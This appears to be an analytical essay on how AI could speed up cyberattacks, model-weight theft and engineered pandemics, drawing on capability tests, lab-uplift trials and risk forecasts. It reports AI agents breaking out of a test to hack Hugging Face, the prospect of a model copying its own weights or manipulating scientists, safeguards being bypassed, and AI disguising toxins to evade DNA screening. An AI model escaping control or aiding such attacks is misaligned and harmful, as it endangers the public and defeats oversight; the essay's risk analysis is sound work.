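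Engineered pandemics fall in the middle. AI can help with design and planning, but the work also requires a laboratory, and Chan and colleagues describe feedback in biology as slower, noisier or costlier than in code. They also point out that an AI system could be superhuman at some sciences but not at handling physical objects. Mirror life is furthest towards the laboratory end, because building the first mirror organism would take a long series of experiments with few earlier results to learn from. These placements reflect the kind of work involved, not measurements.

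Suppose a project at the 95% level and another at the 50% level begin on the same day and would each take ten years without AI. If thinking went 100 times faster, the first would finish after seven months and the second after five years. AI that speeds up only thinking would therefore bring both dangers forward but move them further apart. If physical work also went 25 times faster, the gap would shrink to less than two months. Whether the dangers arrive together depends heavily on the slow physical steps.

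### What could speed up the physical work

Simulation can replace some experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could often do so in fields such as synthetic biology, materials science and robotics. As an example of what specialised AI can already do, they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million, which by some measures would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and comparable data don't exist for most of biology. Teran's *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, calls data collection a significant bottleneck for more powerful biological models. Simulation will probably help first where laboratories have already collected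 the data it needs.

AI could shorten a project by choosing better experiments, without any new equipment. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds of cell experiments, each taking two weeks and depending on the one before. The experiments alone would take nearly two years. If AI planned them so well that ten rounds were enough, they would take 20 weeks, even though the cells grew no faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the best ones. There must be some minimum number of experiments, however, because a few facts about a living thing can be learned only by observing it.

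Automated laboratories could also speed up the experiments themselves. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates a potential acceleration of about 100-fold for mainly cognitive tasks and about 25-fold for mainly physical ones. It cites reports of robotic systems that could work 10 to 100 times faster, mostly in chemistry and materials. By the figures in the table above, a 25-fold gain would greatly speed up even the projects that depend most on laboratory work.

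That reading is probably too generous. A robot that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours a week as a person with a 40-hour job. Much of the remaining gain comes from running many experiments at once, which gives more results per week but doesn't shorten the wait for any single one. A project that has to screen thousands of candidates might well go 25 times faster, but one in which each experiment depends on the last would gain much less. The last column of the table is therefore closer to a best case.

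Access to such laboratories may matter as much as their speed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical experiments as "programmable services" that an AI system could order as needed. Contract research organisations, which biotechnology companies already pay to carry out single stages of their research, could offer these services. According to the paper, disciplines are likely to accelerate at different rates, depending on how well each can remove the bottleneck of testing its ideas. Even in theoretical work, computing costs can limit how many open problems are worth attempting.

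Teran expects cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely, to remove the need for years of hands-on training. They may allow fully automated research within a decade. She adds that safety checks have relied on trained scientists noticing harmful work, so a laboratory without people needs built-in safeguards. Unlike a home computer, a cloud laboratory has operators who can refuse an order. This automation could speed up biological dangers a lot or only a little, depending on who is allowed to use it and for what.

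Robots that can do any manual task would help most, since they could build laboratories as well as work in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but they note that solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production. If humanoid robots followed the same curve, making 100,000 times as many would cut their cost by about 97.5%. People would have to build the first ones, so production would grow fairly gradually at first. Meanwhile, AI could direct human workers to run more experiments.

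The chips and data centres needed for faster thinking already exist, whereas robots and automated laboratories take time to build. Amodei thinks other factors will probably limit what AI can do severely at first, and that AI will gradually find ways around them. Digital risks would therefore probably accelerate first, and risks that depend on laboratory work would follow later. How much later depends on investment in equipment as well as on AI.

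### Slow adoption and regulation

Another objection is that even useful inventions change the world slowly. Narayanan makes this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which draws on work with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. He distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through society. A language model is an invention, for instance, and an AI code editor is a product built with it. He sees a large gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful. On this view, AI's transformative effects unfold over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work at each stage.

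This is a strong argument against a rapid transformation of the whole economy, and it casts doubt on the 300 years of productivity growth in the conservative scenario. It is weaker against dangers that one small group can cause, because an attacker can adopt AI early without waiting for hospitals or factories to do so. The gap between models and products still matters to attackers, since a system that answers expert questions well may be little help with an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. Slow adoption would matter most for the gradual form of loss of control, which depends on people handing over decisions to AI across much of society.

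Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even superhuman AI. Regulation can impose fixed delays. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have contributed. But these obstacles restrain lawful technology more than weapons, because someone who is secretly making a weapon doesn't apply for approval or run clinical trials. Supply chains may still slow such a person down, especially if suppliers check their customers, and experiments slow everyone down.

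Premise 2 therefore holds up well for cyberattacks and for AI itself, where faster thinking removes most of the delay. For engineered pandemics, it is plausible but depends on how much laboratory work AI can shorten or avoid. For mirror life, a large acceleration would take major advances in simulation or laboratory automation as well as in AI. A government that wants early warning of the biological dangers should watch what automated laboratories can do, and who can order work from them, at least as closely as AI benchmark scores.

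## Large-scale cyberattacks

Few steps in a cyberattack require AI to wait. The attacker breaks into a computer system, extends their access to something valuable, and then steals, alters or disables it. The defender tries to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, notice intruders, shut them out and repair any damage. CSET expects AI to affect the balance between attack and defence more directly in cyber than in other domains, because AI is itself a digital technology (*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025).

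A model can also practise hacking the way it practises coding, because software can check whether an attempt on a simulated network succeeded. Hacking and AI research share many skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why something fails and keeping a long project on course. A company that trains a model to do its AI research will therefore tend to make it better at hacking, whether or not it intends to.

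### How fast the capability is growing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the clearest measured trend. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It used each model's success rates to calculate the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

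In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. METR's tests of software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which is consistent with hacking improving along with related skills.

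Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster pace. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more in every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and AISI said it was unclear whether there was one.

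These tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models' abilities. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. If AI progress accelerated sharply next year, these tasks wouldn't show it.

AISI's larger tests simulate whole company networks. One requires a chain of 32 steps through a small, weakly defended network to which the attacker already has some access. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Capability can therefore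 jump without a new model release, which makes progress harder for outsiders to track.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in 12 runs out of 12 and its GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

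The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI had named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), seven months after it first treated a model as "High".

These results don't show that either model could break into any well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error started them further inside the network than AISI intended. Some standard protections were off, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for tests like this one, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, but the test didn't measure how the models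 would perform against a security team that responds to attacks.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests now probably need such defenders, because AI has become too capable for the simpler settings. These tests cost more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, which will make it harder to tell whether a model has improved or merely faced weaker opponents.

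All this progress came before any intelligence explosion, which strengthens the case for premise 2 for cyberattacks. The slowest part of making models better at hacking may be building harder networks to train them on, and AI could help with that too.

### Whether defence keeps pace

Chan and colleagues think cyber defence could keep up with attack, but they add in a note that human organisational processes could still slow defenders down. They cite *Uplifted attackers, human defenders* by Murphy and Stone (2025), which is about "trailing-edge" organisations, the ones slowest to modernise.

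Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) raise the more general question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* If both sides invest more, who benefits? A simple model shows how the answer can change as investment grows. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The number of flaws that the attacker can exploit is then

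100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 60% | Defender fixes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 | 74 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 | 79 |

As both sides get better at searching, the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has also found rises from a small fraction to nearly all. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better AI on both sides first raises the danger and then lowers it. If it fixes half or fewer in time, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. The model's numbers are invented, and a single flaw is sometimes enough for a serious attack. Still, the model shows that the attacker can gain even when both sides have equally good AI, because finding flaws is faster than fixing them.

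Recent attacks suggest that the weak point in cyber defence is fixing flaws. Since September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recorded more attacks that use autonomous AI tools, many of them designed for companies to test their own security. The attackers are finding old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster than before, rather than exploiting new flaws, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Many use cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. These victims needed to do maintenance they had put off for years, not to find their flaws with better AI.

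Some of that maintenance is difficult. Energy companies, for example, run old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet and that operators may be unable to update. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and take offline any systems they can't maintain. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

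AI could help defenders find a larger share of software flaws and, by writing and testing repairs, fix a larger share too. Software fixes also have an advantage over vaccines, since a company can write a fix once and send it to every customer the same day. This helps most where updates install automatically and least with the old industrial equipment that runs power and water supplies, where an attack could do the most harm.

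The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever searches first has the advantage. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to new models. OpenAI already vets people who want to use GPT-6.2 Astra for security work, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but it gives no figures for how many have been fixed.

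The advantage from early access doesn't last long. Edwards and Emberson (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. That is enough time for a software company that can release a fix within days, but it helps little with equipment that takes years to replace. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the British intelligence agency GCHQ is building an AI-powered national cyber defence, which may take five years.

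Recursive self-improvement could lengthen or shorten this lead, depending partly on which developers it speeds up. If every developer's progress went ten times faster, open models would catch up in about 12 days instead of four months. But if only the leading companies could automate their research, their models would pull further ahead, and defenders with access to them would gain more time.

CSET found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. Premise 3, that defences speed up less than dangers, looks likely to be true for organisations that update slowly, but may well be false for those that update quickly. A government that wants to favour defence would probably gain more by helping slow organisations repair and replace their systems than by paying for better tools to find flaws.

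### From costly disruption to global catastrophe

In November 2026, an AI-assisted attack disabled several online systems at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of people couldn't manage their benefits for days. Attackers have also used AI in recent operations against the Canadian government and the European Commission, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Harm of this kind is serious but far below Chin's threshold for a catastrophe, which is several million deaths.

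States have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, although people have long described them as strategic. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict the effects of an operation, must work within complex secrecy rules, and have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and that AI will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve, mainly by easing that shortage.

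The costs of the Zero Energy test support him on this point. At $168 per run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Attacking real networks would cost more and many attempts would fail, but few states could assemble even a hundred expert teams. The other two obstacles are less obviously about labour. An attacker who can break into thousands of networks may still not know what will happen when they all fail at once.

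To kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to shut down vital services in many countries and keep them down for longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine last, which would be difficult. Engineers can often restore software from backups within days, but damaged physical equipment, such as large transformers, takes much longer to replace. An attack that destroyed machinery would therefore be far more dangerous than one that only switched it off.

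Experts disagree about how close such an attack is. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* puts the potential damage at billions of dollars and lists power grids, water and transport as possible targets. Some experts it cites call a takeover of the entire internet far-fetched because the internet is too fragmented. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses AI doomsday scenarios more broadly as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

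Fragmentation offers less protection than it seems to, because many organisations depend on the same few providers for essential computing services. Past software faults have shown that one failure can spread widely, but those faults ended once engineers found the cause. They are good evidence that a single attack could briefly disrupt much of the world, but weak evidence that the disruption could last for months.

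A series of smaller cyberattacks may be more likely to cause severe harm than one enormous attack. Former US officials who spoke to Axios for *Future of Cybersecurity* disagreed about this. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or in five. Others thought that smaller attacks could be just as dangerous if they wiped enough data or shut down enough companies. They would do the most harm if attackers could strike faster than engineers could restore the systems, which AI could make possible.

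Motive also limits the danger. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI makes hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want. Criminals want money, so they need victims who can still pay. States depend on many of the same systems as their enemies and have to fear retaliation. Making attacks easier doesn't remove these reasons for restraint, though a major war might.

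AI systems outside human control might have no such reasons. In a RAND crisis exercise, a global cyberattack turned out, after about a week, to come from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. The scenario was not a forecast, but it illustrates why the worst cyberattacks are hard to separate from loss of control. Without such agents or a major war, large-scale cyberattacks are probably the danger that will speed up first and the least likely to kill millions of people directly.

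### Theft of model weights

Cyberattacks could still make the other dangers worse by letting attackers steal trained AI models. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can try to remove its safeguards through further training. A thief who wanted only a hacking tool would also get any abilities the model had in biology or AI research. One theft could therefore bring forward several dangers from whoever obtained the weights.

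Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring some automated AI research to take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, partly to prevent such theft. An AI system could also be the thief. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a more capable system might copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't control.

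At today's pace, stealing a model may not give a criminal or a state much of a lead. If open models catch up in about four months, a stolen model is soon little better than one anyone can download, and the thief has to pay for the chips to run it. Theft would matter more if developers stopped releasing open models with dangerous biological skills, because it would then be one of the few ways to get such models.

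An intelligence explosion would make AI models more valuable to steal. If the leading company's research were going ten times faster than today, four months of its work would equal more than three years of progress at the current pace. A rival that stole the newest model could skip those years. If it also had enough chips, it could start its own research loop, perhaps with weaker safety precautions. The models available to attackers would also be better at the intrusions needed for such a theft.

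Security at AI companies deserves a higher priority than the direct death toll of cyberattacks would justify, because it also protects against the spread of biological capabilities and against uncontrolled copies of AI systems. The companies are few, wealthy and able to update their systems quickly, so their defences have a better chance of keeping up with attacks than those of thousands of hospitals and power stations.

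## Engineered pandemics

Causing a pandemic takes four broad stages: gathering knowledge, designing or choosing a pathogen, doing the laboratory work, and releasing the result. The first two consist mostly of reading, reasoning and computing, so AI can speed them up a lot. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, materials and the time that living cells take to grow, so someone who stole an AI model would gain a great deal of biological knowledge but would still not have a virus. AI could help plan a release, but the release also requires physical access. An accidental release requires no planning.

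OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 improved a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds. The model's reasoning was useful, but people had to try each suggestion to find out whether it worked.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that even a superintelligent system would need DNA, a laboratory and people to work in it. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he worried that such a system might get around these constraints by manipulating scientists. Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were developing vaccines.

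### Evidence from tests and laboratories

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that studies of the subject were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. Better evidence has appeared since, but it is mixed.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong, and many include a picture. Expert virologists scored about 22%, although they answered only questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% in early 2025, while teams of experts reached only about 40%, Moulange told Wiblin. An answer earns the mark only if it identifies every correct statement, which partly explains the low human scores.

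Many biosecurity experts had assumed that this kind of troubleshooting takes tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, whereas a language model does not. But troubleshooting on paper is only part of laboratory skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

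AI also helps novices solve biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were probably not using the systems' full abilities. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information.

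The advantage nearly disappears when novices have to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience an equipped laboratory, all the materials and eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

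So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success. People with AI also tended to complete more steps of a task before they failed. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about newer models.

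The models seem to have caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. In one task, the trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials on a computer before starting the bench work. The notebooks showed that only 29 ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. That puts the success rate for the bench work at up to 41%, rather than the roughly 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to that level. But several of the models' mistakes were reasoning errors that 2026 models no longer make, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift. No comparable public trial has yet tested novices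 with 2026 models.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience as a security strategy. This seems right even if the barrier is real today, because nobody knows how much of it will remain once the advice is consistently good.

### Who gains most from AI

Moulange thinks researchers have paid too much attention to beginners. He expects AI to help people with intermediate skills most, because beginners fail even with good advice and the best-equipped state programmes need little of it. In Anthropic's tests on people with doctorates in biology, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped participants little, while Claude Opus 4 helped them meaningfully. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 nearly reached a threshold that the company had set in advance as critical.

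The large gains that Zhang and colleagues found among novices don't necessarily contradict this. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of building a pathogen from one in a million to four in a million, and a trained virologist's from 10% to 20%. The virologist is the greater danger, even though the beginner gained more in relative terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

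In a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures, Anthropic found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later test of planning, participants had two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. The company then turned on stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treats CB-1 as reached. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

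### AI-designed viruses

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, distinguishes two dangers. AI may make it easier to do what experts can already do, which is what the trials measure, or it may help experts make something worse than anyone could make before.

The best evidence for the second danger comes from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA, to design complete bacteriophage genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became working viruses. Moulange says that the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that some outperformed natural viruses of the same family.

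A human pandemic virus would be much harder to design than a bacteriophage. Researchers can quickly test in a dish whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria, but they can't test how well a virus spreads through a population that way. Experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the world's best virologists could design such a pathogen with current models. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that specialised biology models could change that, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr in September 2026. Most of these specialised models are already free to download, so their makers can't recall them.

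AI agents may soon make these specialised tools easier to use. Teran expects agents to take over tasks such as genome analysis, which could let small teams do what once took a large, well-funded laboratory. She also expects AI systems to design, test and refine proteins or genomes over hundreds of experiments without a scientist interpreting each result. This would speed up both vaccine research and dangerous work.

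### How likely an engineered pandemic is

Very few people have ever tried to kill on a large scale with disease. Nearly 10,000 people earn doctorates in biology and biomedical science in the United States each year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

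This is a good reason to expect attacks to stay rare, but not necessarily as rare as they are now. If most people who want to cause a pandemic lack the skill, and few skilled people want to cause one, then spreading the skill more widely raises the number of people who have both the skill and the wish. A pandemic could also start by accident, without anyone wanting to cause one.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic caused by lone attackers or very small groups. He multiplies the number of people capable of an attack by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. His baseline is about 89,000 capable people and a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering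 graduates to build a complex virus and also helps to plan attacks. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because he expects people without a doctorate in laboratory biology to try much less often.

The share who would try is the least well-supported number in this calculation, because there are too few past cases to check it against. Righetti estimates it at about 0.3 per million a year for biologists with doctorates. His 90% interval for the AI scenario is 0.15% to about 13%. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

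In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

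Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%, which he considers consistent with the institute's study. The study's 1.5% estimate falls within that range if its condition is treated as met. But that estimate is for 2028 and covers all human-caused epidemics, with or without AI. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves 1.2% for the effect of AI, near the bottom of his range. His event, a pandemic, also sounds larger than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

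A later survey gives more reason to think his estimate is high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question after o3 had matched the virologists. The earlier panel's conditional forecast implied answers near 1.5%, but the median was again 0.3%. The respondents expected 27% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial to complete the core tasks. After learning that only 5.2% did, those who retook the survey lowered their median slightly, to 0.2%.

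| Source | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance if AI helps much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches a top team of virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before the trial results, 0.2% after | 0.7%, if a new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without |
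| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0%, if AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks |
| Moulange, in Wiblin | AI-enabled viral pandemic, in 2026 | none given | 1–2% |

Both surveys use a threshold of 100,000 deaths, far below the several million that Chin requires for a catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophic pandemic must be lower than their figures. Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases. A baseline of 0.2% to 0.3% a year seems reasonable for an epidemic that meets the surveys' threshold, and a figure above 1% a year seems to require AI that gives many people real laboratory skill. Over ten years, a risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 3%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

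### Why a virus outpaces a vaccine

Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself but a vaccine doesn't. Suppose infections double every four days. Going from 100 infections to 100 million takes about 20 doublings, or 80 days. If AI cut the time to design a vaccine from a month to an hour, the design would be ready about seven doublings earlier. But people would still have to test the vaccine, make billions of doses and deliver them. In 2020, companies designed COVID vaccines within weeks of receiving the virus's genome, but the first authorisations after large trials came only in December, and many countries waited much longer for doses.

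Attackers and defenders both have slow physical work to do, but at different times. An attacker does it before the release, when it may go unnoticed and a six-month delay matters little. Defenders who rely on a new vaccine do most of their slow work after the release, while infections keep doubling. Faster thinking on both sides therefore helps the attacker more, unless the defenders have done their slow work in advance.

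### Defences that work against any pathogen

Some of this work doesn't require knowing the pathogen in advance. There may be countless possible pathogens, but they can enter the human body in only a few ways, and a good filter catches airborne particles whichever pathogen they carry. Moulange broadly supports a plan by the biosecurity researcher Andrew Snyder-Beattie that relies heavily on such measures.

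Partial measures can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. If each infected person infects three others, the outbreak shrinks only if measures prevent more than two thirds of infections. Suppose masks prevent half of them and cleaner indoor air prevents 40% of the rest. That leaves 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so each infected person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak fades. With masks alone the number would be 1.5, and with clean air alone 1.8, so the outbreak would grow. If the pathogen spread twice as easily, the outbreak would grow even with both measures, but more slowly than without them, which would leave more time for a vaccine.

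The main defences need very different amounts of preparation. The times below are rough.

| Defence | What it does | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Lets essential workers keep working safely | Months to supply a country's essential workers, much less with stockpiles nearby |
| Air cleaning | Removes or destroys airborne pathogens indoors | Years to install across a country |
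| DNA synthesis screening | Stops suspicious customers and orders | The software exists, but US rules took about three years |
| Early detection | Finds unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or on aeroplanes | Has to be running before an outbreak |
| Vaccines against whole families of viruses | Give some protection before a new strain appears | Several are in mid-stage or late-stage trials |

Early detection gives the other measures more time to work. In the example above, finding an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 100,000 gives people about 40 more days to hand out equipment and reduce contact. Monitoring has to recognise a fragment of a new pathogen, because a search for known pathogens could miss an engineered one.

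Screening acts earlier, when a digital design becomes a physical object. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump replaced the order, the deadline for a new framework passed, and in early 2026 the United States still did not require anyone to screen, according to Transformer. New rules came in late 2026 and drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Most of the delay was political, so better AI would not have shortened it much.

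AI also makes screening harder. Researchers have used AI tools to disguise a known toxin so that standard screening would miss it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software now catches some AI-altered sequences, but the software will need continual updates. Testers can also get around the safeguards on the AI models themselves. Moulange says this now takes them hours instead of minutes on the best closed models, but the safeguards on open models are still easy to remove.

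These imperfect barriers may still prevent most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to build a complex virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25%, but fell back to 0.4% if developers kept leading models closed and hard to misuse, and governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Stopping an attack this way costs far less than containing an outbreak, but a single failure can be enough to start one, so there is a case for building the other defences too.

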